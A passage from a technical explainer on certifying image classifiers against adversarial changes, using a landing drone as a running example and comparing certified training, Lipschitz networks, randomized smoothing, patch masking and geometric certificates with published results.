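The training loss does not have to be a sound bound, because a verifier checks the finished network. Most recent methods use a loss that is not a sound bound, since the strict interval loss restricts the weights more than necessary. SABR, from 2023, computes interval bounds only for a small box around an altered image that an attack has found. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss. With a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss, the drone's image would have a loss of 0.33, only slightly above the attack loss of 0.31. Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar method on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, ordinary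 accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little influence.

Their method, AD-CERT, begins with a teacher network trained adversarially. A second network, the student, learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, while an interval loss keeps its robustness provable. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the student's target margin is ln 9, about 2.2, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

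Comparing the teacher with the student shows the trade-offs of requiring a proof. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, and "withstands attack" is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under every attack in a strong standard set.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Withstands attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
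| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN could prove within 1,000 seconds each. They don't mean that the teachers are fragile. At 8/255 the teacher withstands more attacks than the student, but nobody can prove that it is robust. The student's proofs cover nearly every image that survived the attacks. Making the student provable lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, and the loss grows with the radius.

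### How much certified training has improved

Published scores are a misleading measure of progress because each paper usually reports one network per method, and a method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead mapped the whole trade-off by running 300 automated trials per method and benchmark and keeping the networks that no other network beat on both kinds of accuracy.

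Kaulen and colleagues found that at small radii, the recent methods performed better than their inventors had reported. SABR tends to keep more ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy. But at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods they compared performed about equally well, including plain IBP from 2018. They conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since then.

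They also tested the effect of a bad habit in the field, tuning a method's settings on the same images used to score it. When they tuned on separate images, every method's results got worse. An engineer who wants to predict performance on future frames should therefore treat the published figures as optimistic and keep her own test images out of the tuning.

The search takes a long time, but some of that time is avoidable. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, complete verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

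All these scores come from a complete verifier. The interval bounds that the drone could compute in flight certify no additional images and usually certify fewer. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to verify the last few images.

### Layers that cannot amplify a change

If the engineer knows how strongly a network can amplify a change, she doesn't need a verifier for each image. A network has Lipschitz constant L, in the ℓ2 norm, if for any two inputs x and x′

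‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖,

where F is the list of all its scores. The scores then move at most L times as far as the input.

The certificate follows in a few lines. Change the input by δ, and let the winning score fall by a while a rival's score rises by b. Both movements are part of the total movement of the scores, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. For any two numbers, a + b is at most √2 times √(a² + b²). The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the answer cannot change while

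‖δ‖ < margin/(L√2).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.354. On the drone's image, that covers a change of up to 90 of the 255 steps in one colour value, or about a quarter of a step in every value. With the same margin and L = 1,000, the radius is 0.00035, less than a tenth of a step in one value. The camera records only whole steps, so it can record no other image within that radius of the original.

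A network can easily have a Lipschitz constant L of 1,000. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a change can give a constant of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 would reduce L to about 1, but it would also divide the margin by 1,000, so the radius would not change. Training therefore has to produce a network that combines a low constant with a large margin.

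Brau and colleagues show the difference on the photograph for which ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on that photograph, one-thirtieth of ResNet-56's, but this margin gives it a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times ResNet-56's 0.07.

### Building and training a 1-Lipschitz network

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, have a constant of 1. ReLU also has a constant of 1, so a network made entirely of such layers has L ≤ 1.

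Training normally destroys orthogonality, because each update moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss. One remedy is to add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but training then trades the penalty off against the loss, and the weights end up only close to orthogonal. Another is to compute W from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In two dimensions, this exponential is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.

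The choice of formula affects how much computation the network needs on an embedded processor. For dense layers, the engineer can compute W once after training and store it, so the layer needs no more computation than an ordinary one. Some formulas for convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image, require extra work on the device. Brau and colleagues note that SOC recomputes a series for every input, and that several others need two Fourier transforms per layer.

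L is often estimated with the power method, which approaches the largest stretching factor of each layer's matrix from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. If the estimate is 10% too low in each of ten layers, the product is 65% too low and the radius is almost three times too large. Techniques that approach the factor from above avoid this error.

Training also has to produce large margins. For a target radius ε, a suitable loss penalizes every image whose margin is below L√2·ε and no others. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required margin is 0.71. Another design, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus L√2·ε. If the extra class scores highest, the image has no certificate at that radius, so an ordinary classification loss can train the network for both accuracy and robustness.

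Until recently, these networks did poorly on ImageNet, a set of photographs of objects from 1,000 classes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Its optimiser rotates each orthogonal matrix slightly at every step, which keeps the matrix orthogonal apart from small rounding errors. A correction removes these errors after each pass through the training data.

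LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter merely shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in various directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer relate neighbouring parts of the picture.

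On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. Hu and colleagues describe the first result as an improvement of 3 percentage points over earlier work, which is true when the comparison is with networks trained on the same data. The gain is half a point over BRONet, a 2025 network that was also trained on artificially generated images, and LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is more convincing, since the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

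Even at two bytes each, two billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a small drone. The smallest LipNeXt has 64 million parameters and needs 128 megabytes. On CIFAR-10, it has 81.5% ordinary accuracy and certifies 71.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. If a network of that kind can finish a pass within the drone's 5 milliseconds, it can give a certified radius for every frame with almost no extra computation, because the radius is calculated from the margin between scores the network already produces.

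### Why attention has no such bound

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many vision systems, depend on attention layers. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, which in a vision system represent parts of an image. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with larger weights for those that match it better. The match is measured by a product of the two tokens, so the weights depend on the input, which is why a standard attention layer has no Lipschitz constant.

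In the simplest case, each token is a single number, and the weight that token x₁ gives to token x_j is proportional to e^(x₁x_j). With three tokens, 0, a and −a, the first output is their plain average, which is 0. If the first token then moves slightly away from 0, the output moves (1 + 2a²)/3 times as far. This factor is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it exceeds any fixed constant once a is large enough.

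Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer that receives only images has a finite Lipschitz constant. But each layer's constant depends on how large the tokens can become inside the network, and multiplying these constants over many layers gives a bound too large to be useful.

One attempt to repair the layer replaces the product of tokens with the squared distance between them. This gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the length of the sequence. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz-bounded substitute. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet received certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and these designs have helped more with stable training than with certification.

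An engineer who wants to certify a transformer therefore has three unattractive options. She can use a verifier, which so far works only for very small transformers. She can switch to an architecture like LipNeXt, which borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention. Or she can use a method that does not depend on the architecture.

### Voting under random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that can be certified. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. The certificate applies only to g, so a device that runs f once on the clean image gets no guarantee from it.

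To derive the radius, let p be the probability that f answers "clear" for a noisy copy of x, and suppose p is above one half. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a given p, the worst case is the classifier whose probability of answering "clear" falls furthest after this move. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, that classifier answers "clear" exactly on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

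Only the position along δ then matters, so the problem has a single dimension. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, so that Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x for the region to have probability p. After the move, it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ away, and the probability of "clear" is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half, so that no other class can win, as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That is the certified ℓ2 radius.

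Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p) in this formula, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f. Adding noise therefore gives a Lipschitz bound for a transformer, whose architecture does not provide one.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the device has to estimate it from n noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound. If all n votes agree and the permitted probability of error is α, the bound is α^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce n identical votes with probability below α. The table uses α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5 and assumes unanimous votes, which is the best case.

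| Passes | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ2 radius | Time on the example drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 | 50 milliseconds |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

Ten passes fit the drone's deadline, and ten is also the minimum for any certificate. The bound on p is below one half when nine votes are unanimous (0.46) and when one of ten votes dissents. Even when all ten agree, the radius of 0.0015 is less than half a step in one colour value, so the certificate covers no image the camera could record other than the original. A useful radius takes at least a hundred passes, or ten decision periods.

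Cullen and colleagues note that the passes are independent and can run in parallel. That helps in a data centre, but the drone would need a processor that could run a hundred copies of the network at once within the available power.

Hu and colleagues object that a method with any probability of a false certificate is unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this probability takes far more samples. The first objection has some merit, because the drone makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so α = 0.001 would allow an average of up to 72 invalid bounds an hour. The second seems overstated, because with unanimous votes the number of passes needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the number of passes for a radius of 0.75 from 100 to 300. Running time is the greater obstacle for the drone.

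More noise raises the radius without more passes as long as p stays the same, but it rarely does. With σ = 0.5, the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of half the full range from black to white, and a network trained on clean photographs makes many mistakes on such images. Engineers therefore train f on noisy images or put a denoising network in front of it, though the extra network makes each pass slower.

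*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids much of the sampling by replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculating how noise passes through that. The paper reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A gain this large calls for caution. A linear approximation is accurate only close to the image, but the noise reaches far from it, so the radius is proven only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error. Even with a tenfold speed-up, the 100,000-pass certificate would still take 50 seconds.

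### Smoothing and the ℓ∞ norm

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, which give weak ℓ∞ guarantees for high-dimensional inputs. If each of d input values may change by up to ε, the ℓ2 change can reach ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which 100,000 unanimous votes can provide. For the drone's image, √d is 388, so the same ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With σ = 0.5, that would take roughly 10¹³¹ unanimous votes. With 100,000 votes, the noise would need a standard deviation more than three times the full range of a pixel, which would obscure the image.

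Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise able to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier must have a spread that grows with √d on nearly all pixels. The theorem does not rule out methods that use knowledge of the particular network, but plain smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it is unsuitable for certifying large images against small changes to every pixel.

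### The best certified accuracies

The table lists leading 2025 and 2026 results for methods that give deterministic certificates, plus one older score for comparison. The CNN-7 is the network from Konstantin Kaulen's competition benchmark.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | CNN-7 (2026) | 83.54% | 66.04% |
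| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (2026) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet (2022, history) | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

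The highest score at the larger ℓ∞ radius is four years old and belongs to SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm. This setting suits SortNet unusually well, but at a radius of 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, about nine points below the CNN-7.

On small images, results for the two norms can be compared, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% therefore holds for almost the same set of ℓ∞ attacks as the CNN-7's 66.04%. Without an attack, LipNeXt labels nine more images in every hundred correctly than the CNN-7, but it needed 512 million parameters and generated training images to do so. On an image of the drone's size, the same ℓ2 ball contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 0.25/255, so the comparison no longer holds.

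Generated images help every Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list, but the benefit is limited. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, another 20% would take 16 times as many images.

The table omits smoothing because its guarantee is probabilistic, but smoothing has reached much higher scores on ImageNet. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini reported a certified accuracy of 71% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a denoising network and a large pretrained classifier. That older score still exceeds LipNeXt's 41.2%, which was measured at less than a third of that radius. Smoothing scores can be imprecise, however, because sampling takes so much computation that they are often based on few images. Hu and colleagues point out that most evaluations use at most 1,000. With that many,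 a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many competing methods.

### Choosing for a particular device

Designers should choose a method based first on the attack they expect. Certified training with an ℓ∞ bound is the natural choice against small changes to every pixel. For changes of limited total size, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading current methods.

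The choice between those two depends on where the certificate has to be available. Cullen and colleagues describe Lipschitz methods as up to ten times faster than smoothing, but more restrictive about architecture and often limited to smaller radii. On the drone the difference in speed is larger, because a Lipschitz network needs one pass and smoothing needs at least a hundred. If each frame needs its own radius in flight, only a Lipschitz network can provide a useful one in time. If the engineer needs evidence only about a set of test images, smoothing can certify a large pretrained model that she could neither retrain nor verify. The drone would still have to run enough noisy passes in flight to find the majority answer, because the laboratory results apply only to the majority vote.

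ImageNet scores are a poor guide to how much accuracy the drone would lose. Telling an empty landing spot from an occupied one involves three classes and may need far less detail than telling 1,000 kinds of object apart. The engineer can measure the loss directly by training the same architecture on her own images, with and without the constraint. If the constrained network misses a person in one unaltered frame in 50, and the ordinary one in one in 500, the constrained network will probably injure more people unless attacks are common.

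## Adding patches, rotations and other changes to the certificate

The certificates described so far cover only small changes to pixel values. A sticker on the landing spot, a tilted camera or a passing cloud can change some pixels far more than a useful norm ball allows. An engineer can add such changes to the attack set, but she has to describe each one mathematically and find a proof method that suits the description.

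### Double masking against a single patch

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces the pixels inside one small region, anywhere in the image, with arbitrary content. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers against such attacks by blanking out parts of the image. The engineer has to assume a maximum patch size, set as a square, but the certificate covers a patch of any shape that fits inside that square.

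Suppose the square measures 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the example drone's image. It has 37,249 possible positions, too many to blank out one at a time, so the method uses fewer, larger masks. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, a mask width of 32 + s − 1 pixels guarantees that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one mask. With six mask positions along each side, s is 33, which gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels.

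In flight, the device runs the network on 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, the device returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If a mask's answer never changes, the device returns that answer. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a test image, the engineer runs the network on the clean image under each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs, 666 predictions in all. If every one is correct, the procedure returns the right label for any patch of the assumed size. The proof relies on the mask that hides the patch, since an image under that mask looks the same with or without the attack. The procedure could go wrong in only three ways, and each leads to a contradiction:

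- The 36 first answers could agree on a wrong label, but the mask that hides the patch gives the right one.
- A minority mask with a wrong answer could pass the second round, but one of the masks added to it hides the patch, and the answer for that pair is right.
- The device could fall back on a wrong majority. The mask that hides the patch would then be in the minority, and all its second-round answers would be right, so the device would already have returned its label.

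This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so it applies to the large transformers that verifiers and Lipschitz bounds cannot handle. Using a vision transformer on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, while accuracy on unpatched images fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%.

The certificate covers the whole masking procedure, not a single pass through the network. On the drone, the first round takes 180 milliseconds, or 3.6 decision periods. An attacker who causes a disagreement also triggers the second round, and computing all 666 predictions would take 3.3 seconds.

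### Larger patches, second patches and small objects

Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, which covers a quarter of the image. This matters for a drone because the certificate covers a patch of fixed size in pixels, and the attacker's sheet takes up more pixels as the drone descends. A sheet that spans 32 pixels from a height of 20 metres spans 64 from 10 metres and 128 from 5.

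Underestimating the patch by a single pixel invalidates the proof. With the masks above, a patch 33 pixels wide can start just before the second mask and end just after the first, so neither mask fully covers it. Overestimating does much less harm. Xiang and colleagues found that it barely affects ordinary accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually, so the engineer should choose a generous size.

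Defending against two patches requires applying the masks in pairs, and the certificate has to cover every combination of two pairs. With the same 36 masks, the first round grows to 630 passes, or about 3 seconds on the drone. Certifying one image takes 66,675 passes, or five and a half minutes. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

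Masks can also hide the object the network is supposed to recognise. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied double masking to normally trained classifiers of German traffic signs and certified at most 4.8% of images. One mask could cover the digits on a speed-limit sign, making the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Training on images covered by pairs of masks raised the highest share of certified images to 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy under the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. The gain would look smaller in a comparison with the original method, because Xiang and colleagues already trained on partly covered images by default.

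Training cannot solve this problem for the drone if the person on the landing spot is small enough to fit under the patch. The attack set then includes an image in which printed grass hides the person completely, and no classifier can, even in principle, distinguish that image from one of an empty lawn. A slightly larger person would stick out from under a 32-pixel patch but could still disappear under a 64-pixel mask, so double masking could not certify that image either. Smaller masks would help, but covering every patch position would take more of them. The most dangerous mistake, labelling an occupied spot as clear, is therefore the hardest to rule out with a certificate.

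### Cheaper defences against patches

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer masks. A 3 × 3 set needs nine passes, or 45 milliseconds on the drone, but each mask must be 96 pixels wide, which hides 18% of the image. When Xiang and colleagues used fewer masks on their own hardware, the time fell from 672 to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

*PatchCURE* (2023) generalises double masking by allowing the masks to cover intermediate features instead of pixels. Only the layers after the masks then run repeatedly. If those layers took a tenth of the drone's 5 milliseconds, the first round would take about 22.5 milliseconds instead of 180. However, each intermediate feature must depend on only a small region of the image, or the patch would affect too many features to mask.

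*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch with only one round of masking. The method covers each possible patch with k masks, and when the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly k times. This rule seems to have a gap, because an attacker who changes exactly k answers to the same wrong class, and leaves the rest correct, would get that class returned. The paper's four theorems concern only how many masks are needed to cover a patch, so a safety argument can't use the claim without a further proof that the vote is safe.

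A device that can raise an alarm instead of answering needs only the first round. If the network labels the clean image correctly whenever any one mask is applied, any patch that changes one of those answers also causes a disagreement. Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% certified accuracy for an earlier method of this kind. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its detector can certify nearly all the images it classifies correctly, for patches of about 2%. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which could keep a drone from ever landing.

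Double masking certifies clean images with known labels, which the drone doesn't have in flight. To address this, *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that already contain a patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that can give one image several labels, such as "person" and "object".

### Rotation and interpolation

Rotating the drone's image by one degree shifts points near its edge by about two pixels. Where a white line meets dark grass, this can change a pixel's value by almost the full range, so an ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the rotated image would also contain almost every other image. But the rotated images form only a curve in the space of images, described by one parameter, the angle θ.

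After a rotation, most new pixels correspond to points between the original ones. Bilinear interpolation gives each such point a weighted average of the values of its four nearest pixels. For a point 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down between them, the weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. The weights change with the angle θ, and the point eventually moves into the next group of four pixels, so each new pixel's value follows a curve with kinks.

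DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each of these curves between two straight lines. It samples angles and fits a line below the sampled values, but the curve may still dip below the line between those angles. DeepG therefore calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Suppose the limit is 0.2 per degree, and a one-degree interval is divided into ten equal parts, with the line below the curve at the midpoint of each. No angle in the interval is more than 0.05° from a midpoint, so lowering the line by 0.01 ensures that it never rises above the curve in that interval. DeepG finds the upper line in the same way.

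These lines become a new first layer of the network, whose only input is the angle. A verifier can then split the range of angles into small intervals and prove robustness on each one separately, which is practical because there is only one input.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's slowest steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. The resulting method, Super-DeepG, certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° either way, on a network with 74% accuracy on unmodified images. DeepG certified the same share but took 2,390 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 with fewer sampled angles. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU. Each score comes from only 100 images, so it has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

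On CIFAR-10 networks without special training, the interval-based tool FGV certified at most 23% for the same rotations. It matched Super-DeepG only on networks trained for it, as is usual with interval bounds.

Even a sound proof of this kind covers a simulated rotation rather than a real one. The formula fills the corners of the image with black, whereas a tilted camera would capture more of the lawn. The camera would also sample the scene again instead of averaging pixels from an existing image.

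### Camera motion, object detectors and lidar

When a camera tilts or moves forward, distances in the image change by different amounts in different places. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this kind of bound to these changes in perspective. For camera angles between 0 and 5°, it finds 69% of CIFAR-10 cases robust to roll, but only 10% to pitch and 7% to yaw. For the traffic-sign networks, it certified no cases, and 178 remain undecided because they timed out.

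These proofs use a homography, a mapping between images that is exact for any scene if the camera only rotates, but only for a flat scene if the camera changes position. It is therefore more accurate for an empty lawn than for a person standing on it, whose head shifts more in the image than their feet. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows objects in the same view to undergo different transformations, but each object's motion still needs its own parameters.

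Fewer results exist for systems that locate objects instead of classifying whole images. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that find the runway for a landing aircraft, but so far their method handles only classifiers. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) extends smoothing to transformations of the point clouds that lidar produces by measuring distances with a laser.

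### Brightness and blur

Lighting changes are often easier to describe than rotations because no pixel moves. A change of contrast and brightness turns each pixel value p into ψp + φ, with the same ψ and φ for the whole image. As long as no value reaches pure black or white, this formula is linear in ψ and φ, so a verifier can use it without interpolation error.

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), which Li's dissertation describes, adds random noise to the transformation's parameter, such as the size of a brightness shift, instead of to every pixel. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, as long as no pixel value reaches the limit. The argument for randomized smoothing therefore works with one number instead of the image's 150,528 pixel values. With 100 unanimous votes, noise with a standard deviation of 0.27 is enough to certify any brightness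 shift of up to 0.4. A shift of 0.4 across the drone's whole image has a Euclidean length of 155, far more than noise on individual pixels can certify.

Blur allows a similar shortcut. Two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to one whose variance is the sum of theirs, ignoring effects at the image's edges. A variance cannot be negative, so the noise can follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. If the attacker adds blur of variance t, the probability of any set of outcomes grows by a factor of at most e^(t/μ). The other classes start with a combined probability of at most 1 − p, so they cannot reach one half as long as

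t < μ ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With 100 unanimous votes, the certificate covers added blur of up to about twice the average blur used in the voting, but running 100 passes is still too slow for the drone in flight.

Rotation is harder to certify because rotating an image by 3° and then by 4° interpolates it twice, which gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 7°. The proof has to bound this difference and add a further margin to cover it.

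| Change | Dataset | Source | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 2% of the image | ImageNet | Xiang and colleagues | 62.1% |
| Patch, 25% of the image | ImageNet | Xiang and colleagues | 20.5% |
| Patch, 2.4% of the image | Traffic signs | Saxena and colleagues | 60.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | MNIST | Cohen and colleagues | 98% |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | 65% |
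| Rotation, ±5° | TinyImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | 18% |
| Brightness, ±40% | ImageNet | Li | 70.0% |

The patch and brightness methods score highly on ImageNet because they treat the network as a black box and can use large pretrained models. The rotation scores come from a verifier that has to work through every layer, and they drop sharply as the images become more complex.

### Several norms at once

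If one proof covers an ℓ∞ ball around an image and another covers an ℓ2 ball, together they show that the network gives the same answer throughout both, provided both proofs apply to the same deployed system. The best scores for the two norms come from different networks, so an engineer cannot simply combine them. Even if a single network has certified accuracies of 60% for one norm and 50% for the other, the share of images certified for both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

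She may also need two verifiers because, according to the survey by Li and colleagues, semidefinite relaxation supports only the ℓ∞ norm and curvature-based methods support only ℓ2.

Proving robustness within both balls still does not cover an attacker who makes a small change to every pixel and then a larger change to a few. The resulting image can lie outside both balls, where neither proof applies.

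### Attack sets from a generative model

Rain, fog and dirt on the lens have no simple formula like the one for brightness. One possible substitute is a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The attack set is then every image G(z) with z in a chosen range. An engineer can join G to the classifier and use a verifier to check whether the classifier's output stays the same over that range. Because z is short, the verifier can split the range into smaller pieces, but it has to analyze the layers of both networks.

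The proof is only as good as the model. Take a very simple generator that blends a dry image with a rainy one:

G(z) = (1 − z) × dry image + z × rainy image, with z from 0 to 1.

A proof for this generator covers every stage of the blend, but not the same rain with one drop moved. A better generator can move the drops, but it may never produce a pattern missing from its training data. It may also fail to reproduce the drone's actual frame exactly, which would leave that frame outside the certified set.

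Closing this gap would require proof that every relevant rainy image lies in the set, or close enough to it for another certificate to cover the difference. A test on recorded rain can find images that G cannot produce, but finding none would not prove that none exist. Applying the certificate to real rain therefore relies on an unproven assumption that the relevant images are in or near the set.

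### Changes that happen together

Separate certificates for patches and rotations do not cover a patch in a rotated image. Some combinations can be certified with a short proof. Suppose all 666 masked predictions in double masking are correct and have a certified ℓ2 radius of at least r. Masking cannot increase the ℓ2 norm of a change, so all 666 predictions remain correct after any change with norm below r. The changed image therefore still meets the condition for double masking, and the certificate covers a patch added to it. With a Lipschitz network this takes no extra forward passes, although fewer images will have a large enough margin under every pair of masks.

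Certifying against patches and rotation together takes much longer, because the engineer would have to verify all 666 masked versions of the image over the whole range of angles. At the 3.7 seconds per image that Super-DeepG needed on TinyImageNet, this would take 41 minutes. The masks would also have to be larger if the patch turns with the scene, because a 32-pixel square rotated by 5° needs a 35-pixel square to contain it.

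Adding geometric parameters similarly multiplies the number of problems for the verifier. Cutting one range of angles into 20 intervals produces 20 problems. Adding scaling and shearing, with 20 intervals each, raises that to 8,000, and a fourth parameter raises it to 160,000. At Super-DeepG's fastest speed on CIFAR-10, about 0.1 seconds per interval, three parameters would take around 13 minutes per image and four would take over four hours. The order of the changes can also matter, since shifting an image and then rotating it about its centre gives a different result from rotating it first.

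One proof for all the listed changes together would also cover every smaller combination, provided the range for each change includes the case where it isn't applied. This would be the most useful certificate and the hardest to obtain, and adding another kind of change to the list would require a new proof.

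## Testing the certificate against attacks outside its set

However many changes an engineer adds to the certificate, an attacker can look for one she left out. She has to keep adding to the list because nobody can define the attack set by what an image shows, rather than by how its pixels may differ, in a form that a verifier can use. Every proof therefore covers a limited set of attacks, and only tests can show how the network behaves outside that set.

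### Why the attack set ends up as a list

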